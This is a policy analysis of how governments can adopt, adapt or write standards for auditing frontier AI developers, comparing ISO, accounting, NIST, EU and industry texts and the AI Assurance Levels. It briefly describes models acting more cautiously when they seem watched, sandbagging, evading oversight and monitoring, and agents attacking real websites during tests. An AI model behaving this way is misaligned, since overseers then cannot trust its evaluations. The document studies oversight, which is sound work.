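# Adopting, adapting or writing standards for auditing frontier AI developers

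## What an audit standard contains and the three ways to obtain one

An audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent examination of the developer's claims, controls or systems against stated criteria, ending in a signed report. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models; California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Audit standards are written rules on what to measure the developer against, how to gather and weigh evidence, who may do the audit and who supervises the auditors. A government that wants such audits can adopt existing standards, adapt them or write its own.

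A government can also require audits first and leave the standards for later. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law uses this wording. The phrase refers to an established body of rules in financial auditing, but there is very little for it to refer to in frontier AI. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails.

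The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same gap. In this voluntary one-page agreement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised outside audits, but according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it neither sets out what an auditor must test nor names any auditors. In December the signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may therefore work for up to a month without agreed minimum standards to hold the company to.

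### Audit, evaluation and certification

Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* describes how policymakers use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for quite different work. Her team sorted a large number of assessment efforts by the independence of the assessor and the specificity of the question. Specificity ranges from probing a system with no fixed list of harms in mind to checking one precise fact. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a set bias metric, is near the specific end. Its audits produce results that can be compared across organisations, but Bogen considers them poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. A legislator who requires an "audit" without specifying further could get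 either an open-ended search for harms or a narrow check.

From here on, an evaluation means a test of a model, in which the evaluator gives it tasks and measures what it does, for instance whether it can break into a computer system. An audit may use those results as evidence, but it covers more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper warns against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model can do well on every test even if its developer guards the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) badly, or internally runs a more dangerous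 model that no outsider has tested.

Test results can also depend on who the model thinks is asking. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, whose researchers kept the tasks the same but varied the apparent identity of the person giving them. The effects were small on average, but when a model took the user for an AI lab employee, its answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised who was asking, but the researchers can no longer see this in newer models. An auditor therefore needs some way, beyond the test score itself, to judge how far the score carries over to ordinary use.

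Certification is narrower than either. A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or an organisation meets a standard, and the holder can show it to customers and regulators. It is either granted or refused, so it requires a pass mark. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) asked whether the pass mark for an AI system should be 50%, 80%, 81% or something else, and had no settled answer. An audit report doesn't need a pass mark. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations. As long as experts dispute the thresholds, a report like this is probably more useful than a certificate, though harder for a foreign regulator to accept at a glance.

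### The four layers of an audit regime

Suppose a developer has published a rule that a model has no connection to outside networks during a hacking test. The example is realistic, since Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked business and government websites this year during tests of their hacking ability. To find out reliably whether the developer kept its rule, a government needs four layers of standards.

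The bottom layer is the criteria the auditor measures the developer against. In this case the criterion is the company's own rule. A bill before the New York State Senate takes that approach. It would require an outside verifier to report each year on whether a large developer had complied with its own frontier AI framework, the document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The drawback is that a vague framework is easy to comply with. Lawmakers can reduce this vagueness by listing what the framework must cover, as Illinois does. Its list includes the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight.

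Criteria can also come from an industry-wide technical standard, but none exists yet for containment. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that some 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed in October 2026 that a new body should set one. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes rather than to any existential danger from AI. A containment criterion would be useful on either view. Until one exists, each developer's engineers decide for themselves what "no connection to outside networks" means.

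Engagement standards govern how the auditor plans the work, gathers evidence, judges materiality (how serious a departure must be before it affects the conclusion), documents the work and presents the conclusion. They address questions such as whether the auditor must read the network logs or can rely on an engineer's account, how many test runs make a fair sample, and whether a four-minute live connection in one run out of several thousand is a material breach of the developer's rule. Two competent auditors using the same criterion but different engagement standards could reach opposite conclusions.

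Brundage and colleagues offer a partial answer with four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much confidence they can support. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They recommend the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think the top two are feasible yet. They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions fail, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An annual report on containment arrangements may therefore describe a system that the developer has since replaced.

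Auditor requirements specify who may do the audit. For the containment rule, the team needs someone who understands network configuration, and nobody on it should have built the test environment. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, sets a minimum for independence: frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings.

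The same forum has a longer standard, AEF-1, whose details are disputed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a hostile but specific critique, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the audited company but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. If he is right, a government that adopted AEF-1 word for word would also adopt these gaps.

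The remaining layer is auditor oversight, which consists of licensing, accreditation, inspection and discipline. An oversight body must be able to inspect an auditor's file and withdraw its licence if, for example, nobody checked the network logs. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The new body could revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of state licensing for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body in Illinois has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. An official who sees only the redacted version will struggle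 to judge whether the auditor did the job.

This layer matters more than its place at the end suggests, because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind that state's auditor legislation, told Jefferson Public Radio that such contracts can create a conflict of interest. Competition can make the problem worse. Faveri and colleagues feared a race to the bottom among the programmes that train and credential AI auditors, with each cheaper and quicker than the last. A practising auditor also argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism he describes does not depend on that interest.

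### Adopting, adapting and writing

An authority adopts a standard when it takes it over without technical change, which standards bodies call identical adoption. It adapts a standard when it takes it over with changes that it states and explains, which is formally called modified adoption. It writes a standard when it drafts its own, even if the drafters read everyone else's first. Adapting differs from writing because the authority explains its changes, so a foreign reader who knows the original can see from a list exactly where the adapted standard departs from it. If the authority rewrites the text without such a list, the reader has to study the whole standard.

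A government can adopt standards from another regulator or from an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Another regulator's standards come with guidance, past decisions and officials who can explain what a clause was for. But they were written to fit that regulator's statutes, and they may change whenever its legislature wants something different. An international body writes for many countries and answers to no single legislature, so its standards are easier to adopt elsewhere. However, it has no enforcement record to consult, and its wording is often general because so many members had to agree to it.

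American states have so far borrowed mostly from each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois statute closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Britain is closer to the start of writing its own standards. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models for three years, announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it will work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not seek to make them mandatory.

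A government can take a different route for each layer. Illinois took most of its criteria from its neighbours, added an audit duty with its own conditions for auditors, and left the engagement standards to the auditing profession. California wrote its own registration and independence rules for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state lets them refer to ISO, national auditing bodies and the federal standards institute NIST for their procedures. This division makes sense because legislators have views about which dangers the public should be protected from, but few have views about audit methods such as sampling. Oversight is the hardest layer to borrow because a government can adopt a text written elsewhere but still needs its own inspectorate with legal powers.

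A government that borrows one layer and writes another has to check for itself that the two fit together. Cooley (2026) observes that AI audits, unlike traditional compliance exercises, involve complex judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work. An engagement standard for confirming that a document exists will not help an auditor much in judging whether a containment measure is adequate.

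### Certainty, recognition and capacity

After a law passes, developers do not know which records to keep, and auditors do not know what work they are offering to do, until its standards are settled. Cooley advises companies to start preparing well before the first audit, because governance that can withstand an audit takes a long time to build. The uncertainty ends sooner if a standard is borrowed than if it is written from scratch. However, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for AI policy in general: premature rules risk entrenching ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. If a borrowed standard fits badly, replacing it brings a second period of uncertainty.

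Recognition across borders also favours borrowing, because a regulator can accept a foreign audit more readily when the auditor worked to standards it already knows. Identical adoption helps most. Each modification gives the foreign regulator something to examine, and a newly written standard has no existing recognition to rely on. Changes that suit a standard to local law therefore make it harder to recognise abroad. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finnish foreign ministry figures cited by Jefferson Public Radio, but a country can support that call without accepting anyone else's report.

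A country also needs people who can apply the standard. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role the audit team lacks. A regulator need not employ such a team, but it needs people who can read the team's report and notice what is wrong with it. Adopting an existing standard saves the work of drafting but reduces the need for this expertise very little. Writing a standard requires more experts at the start, but it gives them practice. A country with few specialists therefore has good reason to adopt a standard, although doing so means giving up one way to train more.

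### The same developers in every jurisdiction

In most fields where audits are routine, there are many auditees, and many of them are local. Each company keeps its own accounts, and each audit produces new information. A country with unusual standards mostly inconveniences its own firms.

A handful of developers build frontier AI, and they sell the same models almost everywhere. The three American state laws share their main definitions and thresholds, so they cover largely the same companies and models. Auditors working for different governments would ask for the same containment logs and interview the same safety staff. A second audit would expose the developer's most sensitive material again and take more time from the few people qualified to do the work. Differences between national standards therefore do more harm here than in an ordinary audit market, which strengthens the case for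 adoption.

There are still reasons to have more than one audit. If every government relied on a single report, one auditor's mistake would affect them all. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want several evaluating organisations working inside each company, free to share where their conclusions differ. Governments may also have different questions about the same model, because their laws differ or because an incident happened on their territory. A further audit is worth its cost when it brings in a different auditor or addresses a different question, but worth much less when it differs only in the wording of the standard.

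## Which existing standards could be used for frontier AI

A government that wants to adopt or adapt an existing standard can choose among texts from international standards bodies, the accounting profession, public authorities and the AI industry. None of them covers all four layers for a frontier developer, because most were written for something else, such as a company's management routines or the safety of a single model. Under several of them, an auditor could also follow every rule and still not find out whether the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are any good.

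### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and have its top management review the results. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. The criteria are general enough that a hospital buying AI software can apply the same text as a company training frontier models.

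Two companion standards govern the bodies that issue certificates. One of them, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to management systems of every kind, including those for quality and environmental protection. The auditor first reads the documents to see whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works as described. The organisation must correct any major departure from the requirements before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. A certification body may not act as a consultant on a management system it certifies.

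ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI, mainly about what the audit team must know. The British Standards Institution presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*. Hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and AI developers themselves provide many of the services.

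Together, the three standards are the most complete candidate on paper. They supply criteria, engagement standards and auditor requirements, and accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, supply some of the oversight.

### A valid certificate with inadequate tests

Suppose a developer's written procedure requires a hacking test before every release. The test has 40 exercises, and a model passes if it solves fewer than eight. Staff give the model each exercise once, without the software tools a real attacker would use. They also leave its safety training active, so it refuses some exercises. The model solves three, a manager signs the result, and the company releases the model.

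This test is a poor measure of what the model could do for a determined attacker. It counts refusals as failures, although attackers can often get around them. It also gives the model only one try at each exercise, so it will usually miss an exercise that the model solves 10% of the time. Someone who can make 20 independent tries at that exercise has an 88% chance of at least one success.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose its own test method and pass mark, and the certification auditor samples records of past tests without running new ones. A developer can therefore conform and get its certificate by showing the auditor a written test procedure, a pass mark, a signed record for each release and a risk assessment that lists cyberattacks, provided that staff describe the same procedure in interviews. An audit team that knows AI management systems well may have nobody who has ever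 tested a model's hacking ability.

A sharp auditor could object that ISO/IEC 42001 requires measurement methods that produce valid results, and that a test that treats refusal as inability arguably doesn't. But the auditor would need an accepted way to test for hacking ability, and the standard doesn't contain one. The company could reply that it followed its own method, as the standard requires.

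The scope of the certificate is another weak point. The organisation decides which activities its management system covers, so a certificate for a public chat service need not cover a more capable model that only the company's researchers use. A reader could then mistake a correct finding about the chat service for a finding about the whole company, the kind of mistake Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

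The certificate still has some value because it shows that somebody is responsible for the hacking test, that records exist and that the company has a routine for dealing with known problems. A more technical auditor would need all of that. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certificate holders from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms, and a government should likewise not treat the certificate as evidence that a product conforms.

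### Assurance standards from accounting

Accountants also examine things other than financial statements, such as sustainability reports. Outside the United States, they commonly use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000 suits AI because it is meant for subjects that do not fit traditional financial auditing. BABL AI, an AI auditing firm, would benefit if governments agreed, but its description of the standard is accurate.

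ISAE 3000, an engagement standard, separates five roles, which at a frontier developer would work roughly as follows. The developer is the responsible party. The measurer or evaluator, which could be the developer's own test team or an outside laboratory, applies the criteria to the subject. The engaging party commissions the work, the practitioner gathers evidence and signs the conclusion, and the intended users rely on it. BABL AI notes that a regulator can be the engaging party. A government could therefore use the standard without letting the developer choose the auditor.

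Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must decide before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable. They have to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and precise enough for different people to apply them with reasonably consistent results. A commitment to "appropriate testing" in a safety framework would probably be too imprecise. Using ISAE 3000 could therefore push developers to write clearer frameworks, because a careful practitioner would refuse to report on a vague one.

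The standard offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a conclusion directly, for example that the developer complied in all material respects. Limited assurance involves less work, and the practitioner reports only that nothing came to their attention that suggests a material departure.

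The rule from the previous section, that a model has no connection to outside networks during a hacking test, illustrates the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. Suppose the developer carried out several thousand test runs and 1% of them had a live connection. A practitioner giving limited assurance might interview the engineers, read the alert summaries and look at 25 randomly chosen logs. The chance that this sample includes none of the breaches is 78%. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would first check whether the logs can be trusted and then take a larger sample. With 300 logs, that chance falls to about 5%. ISAE 3000 leaves both sample sizes to professional judgement, and in frontier AI there is little past practice to guide that judgement.

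The American attestation standards, issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, have the same two levels under different names: an "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. They also allow "agreed-upon procedures", in which the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. If a law requires only "a report by an independent accountant", a developer could comply with a report on a short list of easy steps.

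The Illinois law's wording points to the rules for financial audits, but an auditor assessing whether a developer complied with its safety framework would find more usable guidance in the attestation standards.

The developer with the weak hacking test could get a clean report under either set of standards. If the criterion is "run the 40 exercises before release", the developer complied. But criteria must be complete, so the practitioner has grounds to ask whether the exercises leave out something that users of the report would want to know. Answering that takes someone who understands hacking. Both sets of standards let the practitioner bring in an expert, but the practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion and must understand the expert's work well enough to evaluate it.

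### NIST's framework and CAISI

The US standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation selects ways of testing for the risks it has identified and documents the results. The framework is voluntary, and NIST states that it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. An auditor can use it as a checklist of topics, but it has no threshold for judging a model's score on a hacking test and no rules on how much evidence to gather. ISO/IEC 42001 has much the same gap, but the NIST framework also lacks a certification system.

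A foreign government that adopted the NIST framework would also be relying on a text that can change with American politics. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, joint testing with CAISI and the British AI Security Institute led to improvements in OpenAI's systems. CAISI therefore has practical experience that the drafters of general management standards lack. But most of that experience so far is in evaluating models, and an audit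 also needs rules for examining the company.

CAISI's counterparts abroad have begun to write shared guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has issued a best-practice document on third-party evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now concentrates on the science of evaluation. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The document is a candidate for the auditor requirements layer, at least for audit team members who test models.

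Other American arrangements have very little published text that others could adopt. Developers can submit a model to the White House for review up to 30 days before release, but Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that the administration has published neither the eligibility rules nor the review process. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal of October 2026 would go further by having NIST write risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify before release that developers meet federal safeguards. It remains a proposal by a member of the Senate minority.

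### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models that could pose "systemic risks". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Signing the code is voluntary and helps developers show compliance with the act.

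Of the candidates from public authorities, the chapter has the most specific criteria. A signatory must write a safety and security framework and assess each model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, protect the model's weights against theft, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must also make a state-of-the-art effort to bring out what the model can do. The hacking test with 40 single attempts would not meet this requirement, because attackers can use tools and try again.

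The code calls for external evaluators both before and after release. Before release, the signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but then it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some readers take provisions like these to imply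 a need for independent auditors.

That reading goes beyond the text. The external evaluators test a model, but the code does not require them to sign a conclusion on whether the company followed its framework. It has no rules on materiality or the form of an audit opinion, and it does not set up an inspectorate for the evaluators. A government that adopted the chapter as criteria would have to find the other layers elsewhere. The exception for developers that cannot find evaluators matters more in countries with few specialists, because a developer there could honestly invoke it every year.

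### The AI Assurance Levels in detail

The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues address how deep an audit has to go before anyone should rely on it, a question the code leaves open. They are a proposal from researchers, and no standards body has adopted them. Each level gives auditors the access from the level below and adds more.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
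|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results picked out from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice in the sampled areas | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
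| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, for example through compromised monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

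At AAL-1 the auditor runs a private set of tests, so the developer with the weak hacking test could no longer rely on its own. The auditor could switch off the filters and try the exercises again with better tools. At AAL-2 the auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's internal tests, check for "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, and confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. This last check addresses what Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift", in which a new tool or a looser filter can change a system's risks even when the underlying model stays the same.

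The lower levels borrow vocabulary from accountants, as the paper's sample conclusions show. At AAL-1, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks, that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which is the negative form used in limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor confirms having reproduced the company's internal tests and says the company followed its release procedure, which is the positive form of an opinion. By the paper's own account, AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

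In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1, its recommended baseline, as immediately achievable. It projected that AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, would be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. It estimated that AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were very uncertain and depended on significant investment beginning soon.

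The cost estimates are just as rough. An AAL-1 engagement might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even the higher figures are small for a company that trains frontier models. Qualified people are probably scarcer than money, since AAL-2 calls for accredited evaluators, possibly with subcontractors for security and biology, and no accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors exists yet.

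Requirements for auditors also get stricter with each level. An AAL-1 auditor must make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, the auditor needs several sources of revenue and must observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and audit work. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

A law could require "at least AAL-2" to rule out audits that consist of a quick reading of documents. But the levels don't specify sample sizes or materiality thresholds, so two auditors could both claim AAL-2 for quite different amounts of work. ISAE 3000 has a developed structure for evidence and reporting, which the levels only sketch, but it has nothing specific to AI. The levels have that AI content, so the two would fit together fairly well. A government could require an ISAE 3000 engagement with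 the access and methods of AAL-2.

Either way, the standard has to specify what happens when a developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as international and American rules for financial auditors already provide. Under such a rule, a developer that withheld the network logs would not get a clean report.

### Standards written by the industry

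The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, says outside assessment can confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the developer lacks. It recommends such assessments "where appropriate". That qualification is reasonable for a voluntary practice, but a law that copied it would let the developer decide whether an assessment is appropriate.

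OpenAI has also published a playbook on what an outside evaluation should disclose. These details include the exact system tested, the tools it had, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers of a report with those details would have seen immediately that the hacking test was weak. The playbook is useful material for an engagement standard, even though it comes from a developer.

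The Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June 2026 with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia plans to turn general standards such as those of ISO into criteria that an assessor can check, with guidance on how to check them. A company would be assessed only on the modules relevant to its role, and would pass its evidence to the companies that build on its product. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* illustrates this with a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, another adapts it to assess candidates and a third connects it to the employer's systems. Each would provide evidence for its own part without repeating the others' work.

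This would save much duplicated work, but it has limits for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that safe components do not always make a safe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software lets it act over many steps. Evidence about the model alone cannot show whether the whole system is safe. Any mistake in the developer's original assessment would also affect every company that relied on it.

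The AI Evaluator Forum represents independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's public launch in San Diego, announced a new standard for independent evaluations. The forum's texts mainly set requirements for auditors, especially on independence, and the gaps that Bak-Coleman alleges in AEF-1 also concern those requirements. The texts are less useful to an auditor deciding whether 40 exercises make an adequate hacking test.

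The most ambitious private plan comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch a standards authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It could therefore supply criteria, auditor requirements and some of the oversight, but nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers.

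The idea goes back to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Scripps News describes his version as a partnership, with government oversight, industry funding and a staff of independent experts. The Treasury secretary reportedly considered a similar agency under the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the administration, according to Stan, and the companies continued without government oversight.

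That change removes much of what makes FINRA work. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally must belong to it. A developer that disliked the new authority's standards could presumably leave. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, so Meta might never join.

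CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them. Cohere competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but his point holds regardless. Large developers can harm the public by making a standard's tests easy to pass, or harm rivals by making the tests so expensive that only large companies can afford them.

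Clubic raises the same concern about Appia, whose founders will have to follow the rules they write. Appia's specifications could also create business for the assessors and the insurer among its members. However, no single company owns Appia, its specifications will be public, and it plans an advisory council with academics, governments and civil society. These arrangements make it harder for one company to capture the process, but they do less to counter a preference that all the large members share, such as a dislike of giving auditors access to unreleased models.

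Excluding the developers altogether would also be a mistake, because they know more than anyone about how their systems fail. A better safeguard is to separate drafting from approval. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that inspects auditors, with the government having the final say on the standards. A jurisdiction could likewise consider Appia's specifications or the laboratories' standards and approve only the useful parts that it has checked.

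Company commitments abroad suggest that more standards will be drafted. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

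### The case for a standing board

All these candidates are fixed texts, and *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the underlying problem. According to the paper, fixed audit standards for AI are harmful as well as insufficient, because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. It proposes a permanent board that would develop audit methods and keep revising them.

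Manheim and colleagues point to how quickly AI systems change. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle images, so an audit standard suited to the first version would have been useless for the later one. Capabilities can also appear without any change to the model. Early language models only produced text, so auditors had no reason to test whether they could carry out plans. In early 2023, the program AutoGPT linked several instances of a model together to do that. They conclude that auditors should examine the whole development process, from data collection to monitoring after release, as well as the company's safety culture.

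The argument is strong for criteria and test methods but weaker for the other layers. The examples all concern what to test, while rules on evidence, conflicts of interest and the form of a conclusion change much more slowly. The paper mentions that COBIT, a framework used in auditing computer systems, dates back at least to the 1990s. A government could therefore use an engagement standard such as ISAE 3000 for the long term and have a board revise the dangerous-capability tests several times a year.

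Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries have captured standard-setters in other fields, and they want the people affected by AI to take part in setting standards. The laboratories' planned authority would be a kind of standing board and could revise its tests quickly, but it would also be the kind most exposed to capture.

### Candidates by layer

Any workable audit regime will have to combine several of these sources. The table shows the main layers each source covers and what an auditor using it alone would not test.

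| Candidate | Layers covered | What the auditor or evaluator does | What stays untested at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Criteria | Checks that the management system exists and works as described | Whether the dangerous-capability tests are adequate; models outside the certificate's scope |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Engagement standards, auditor requirements | Reviews documents, interviews staff, samples records | The models themselves |
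| ISAE 3000 and US attestation standards | Engagement standards, some auditor requirements | Gathers evidence against stated criteria and gives reasonable or limited assurance | Anything the criteria omit |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Criteria | Uses it as a list of topics to examine | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Criteria, some requirements for evaluators | Tests models for systemic risks before and after release | Whether the company as a whole followed its framework |
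| AI Assurance Levels 1 and 2 | Engagement standards, auditor requirements | Tests models independently; at level 2, also repeats internal tests and examines company practice | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated deception |
| AI Evaluator Forum standards | Auditor requirements | Meets conditions on independence | Adequacy of the tests and of company practice |
| Appia Foundation (planned specifications) | Criteria, engagement standards | Checks the modules relevant to a company's role | Risks that arise only when components work together |
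| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Criteria, auditor requirements, some auditor oversight | Would follow the authority's standards for testing and incident reporting | Unknown until the authority publishes its standards |

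## How a borrowed standard enters law, unchanged or modified

These texts bind nobody until a legislature or regulator gives them legal force. The four common ways to do this differ mainly in who controls later changes. Suppose a country borrows an audit standard whose 2026 edition requires auditors to repeat a developer's hacking test with one attempt at each exercise. In 2028 the publisher issues a new edition that requires ten attempts and the tools a real attacker would use. Whether auditors in that country must then follow the new edition depends on how the country's law refers to the standard.

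### Naming a dated edition

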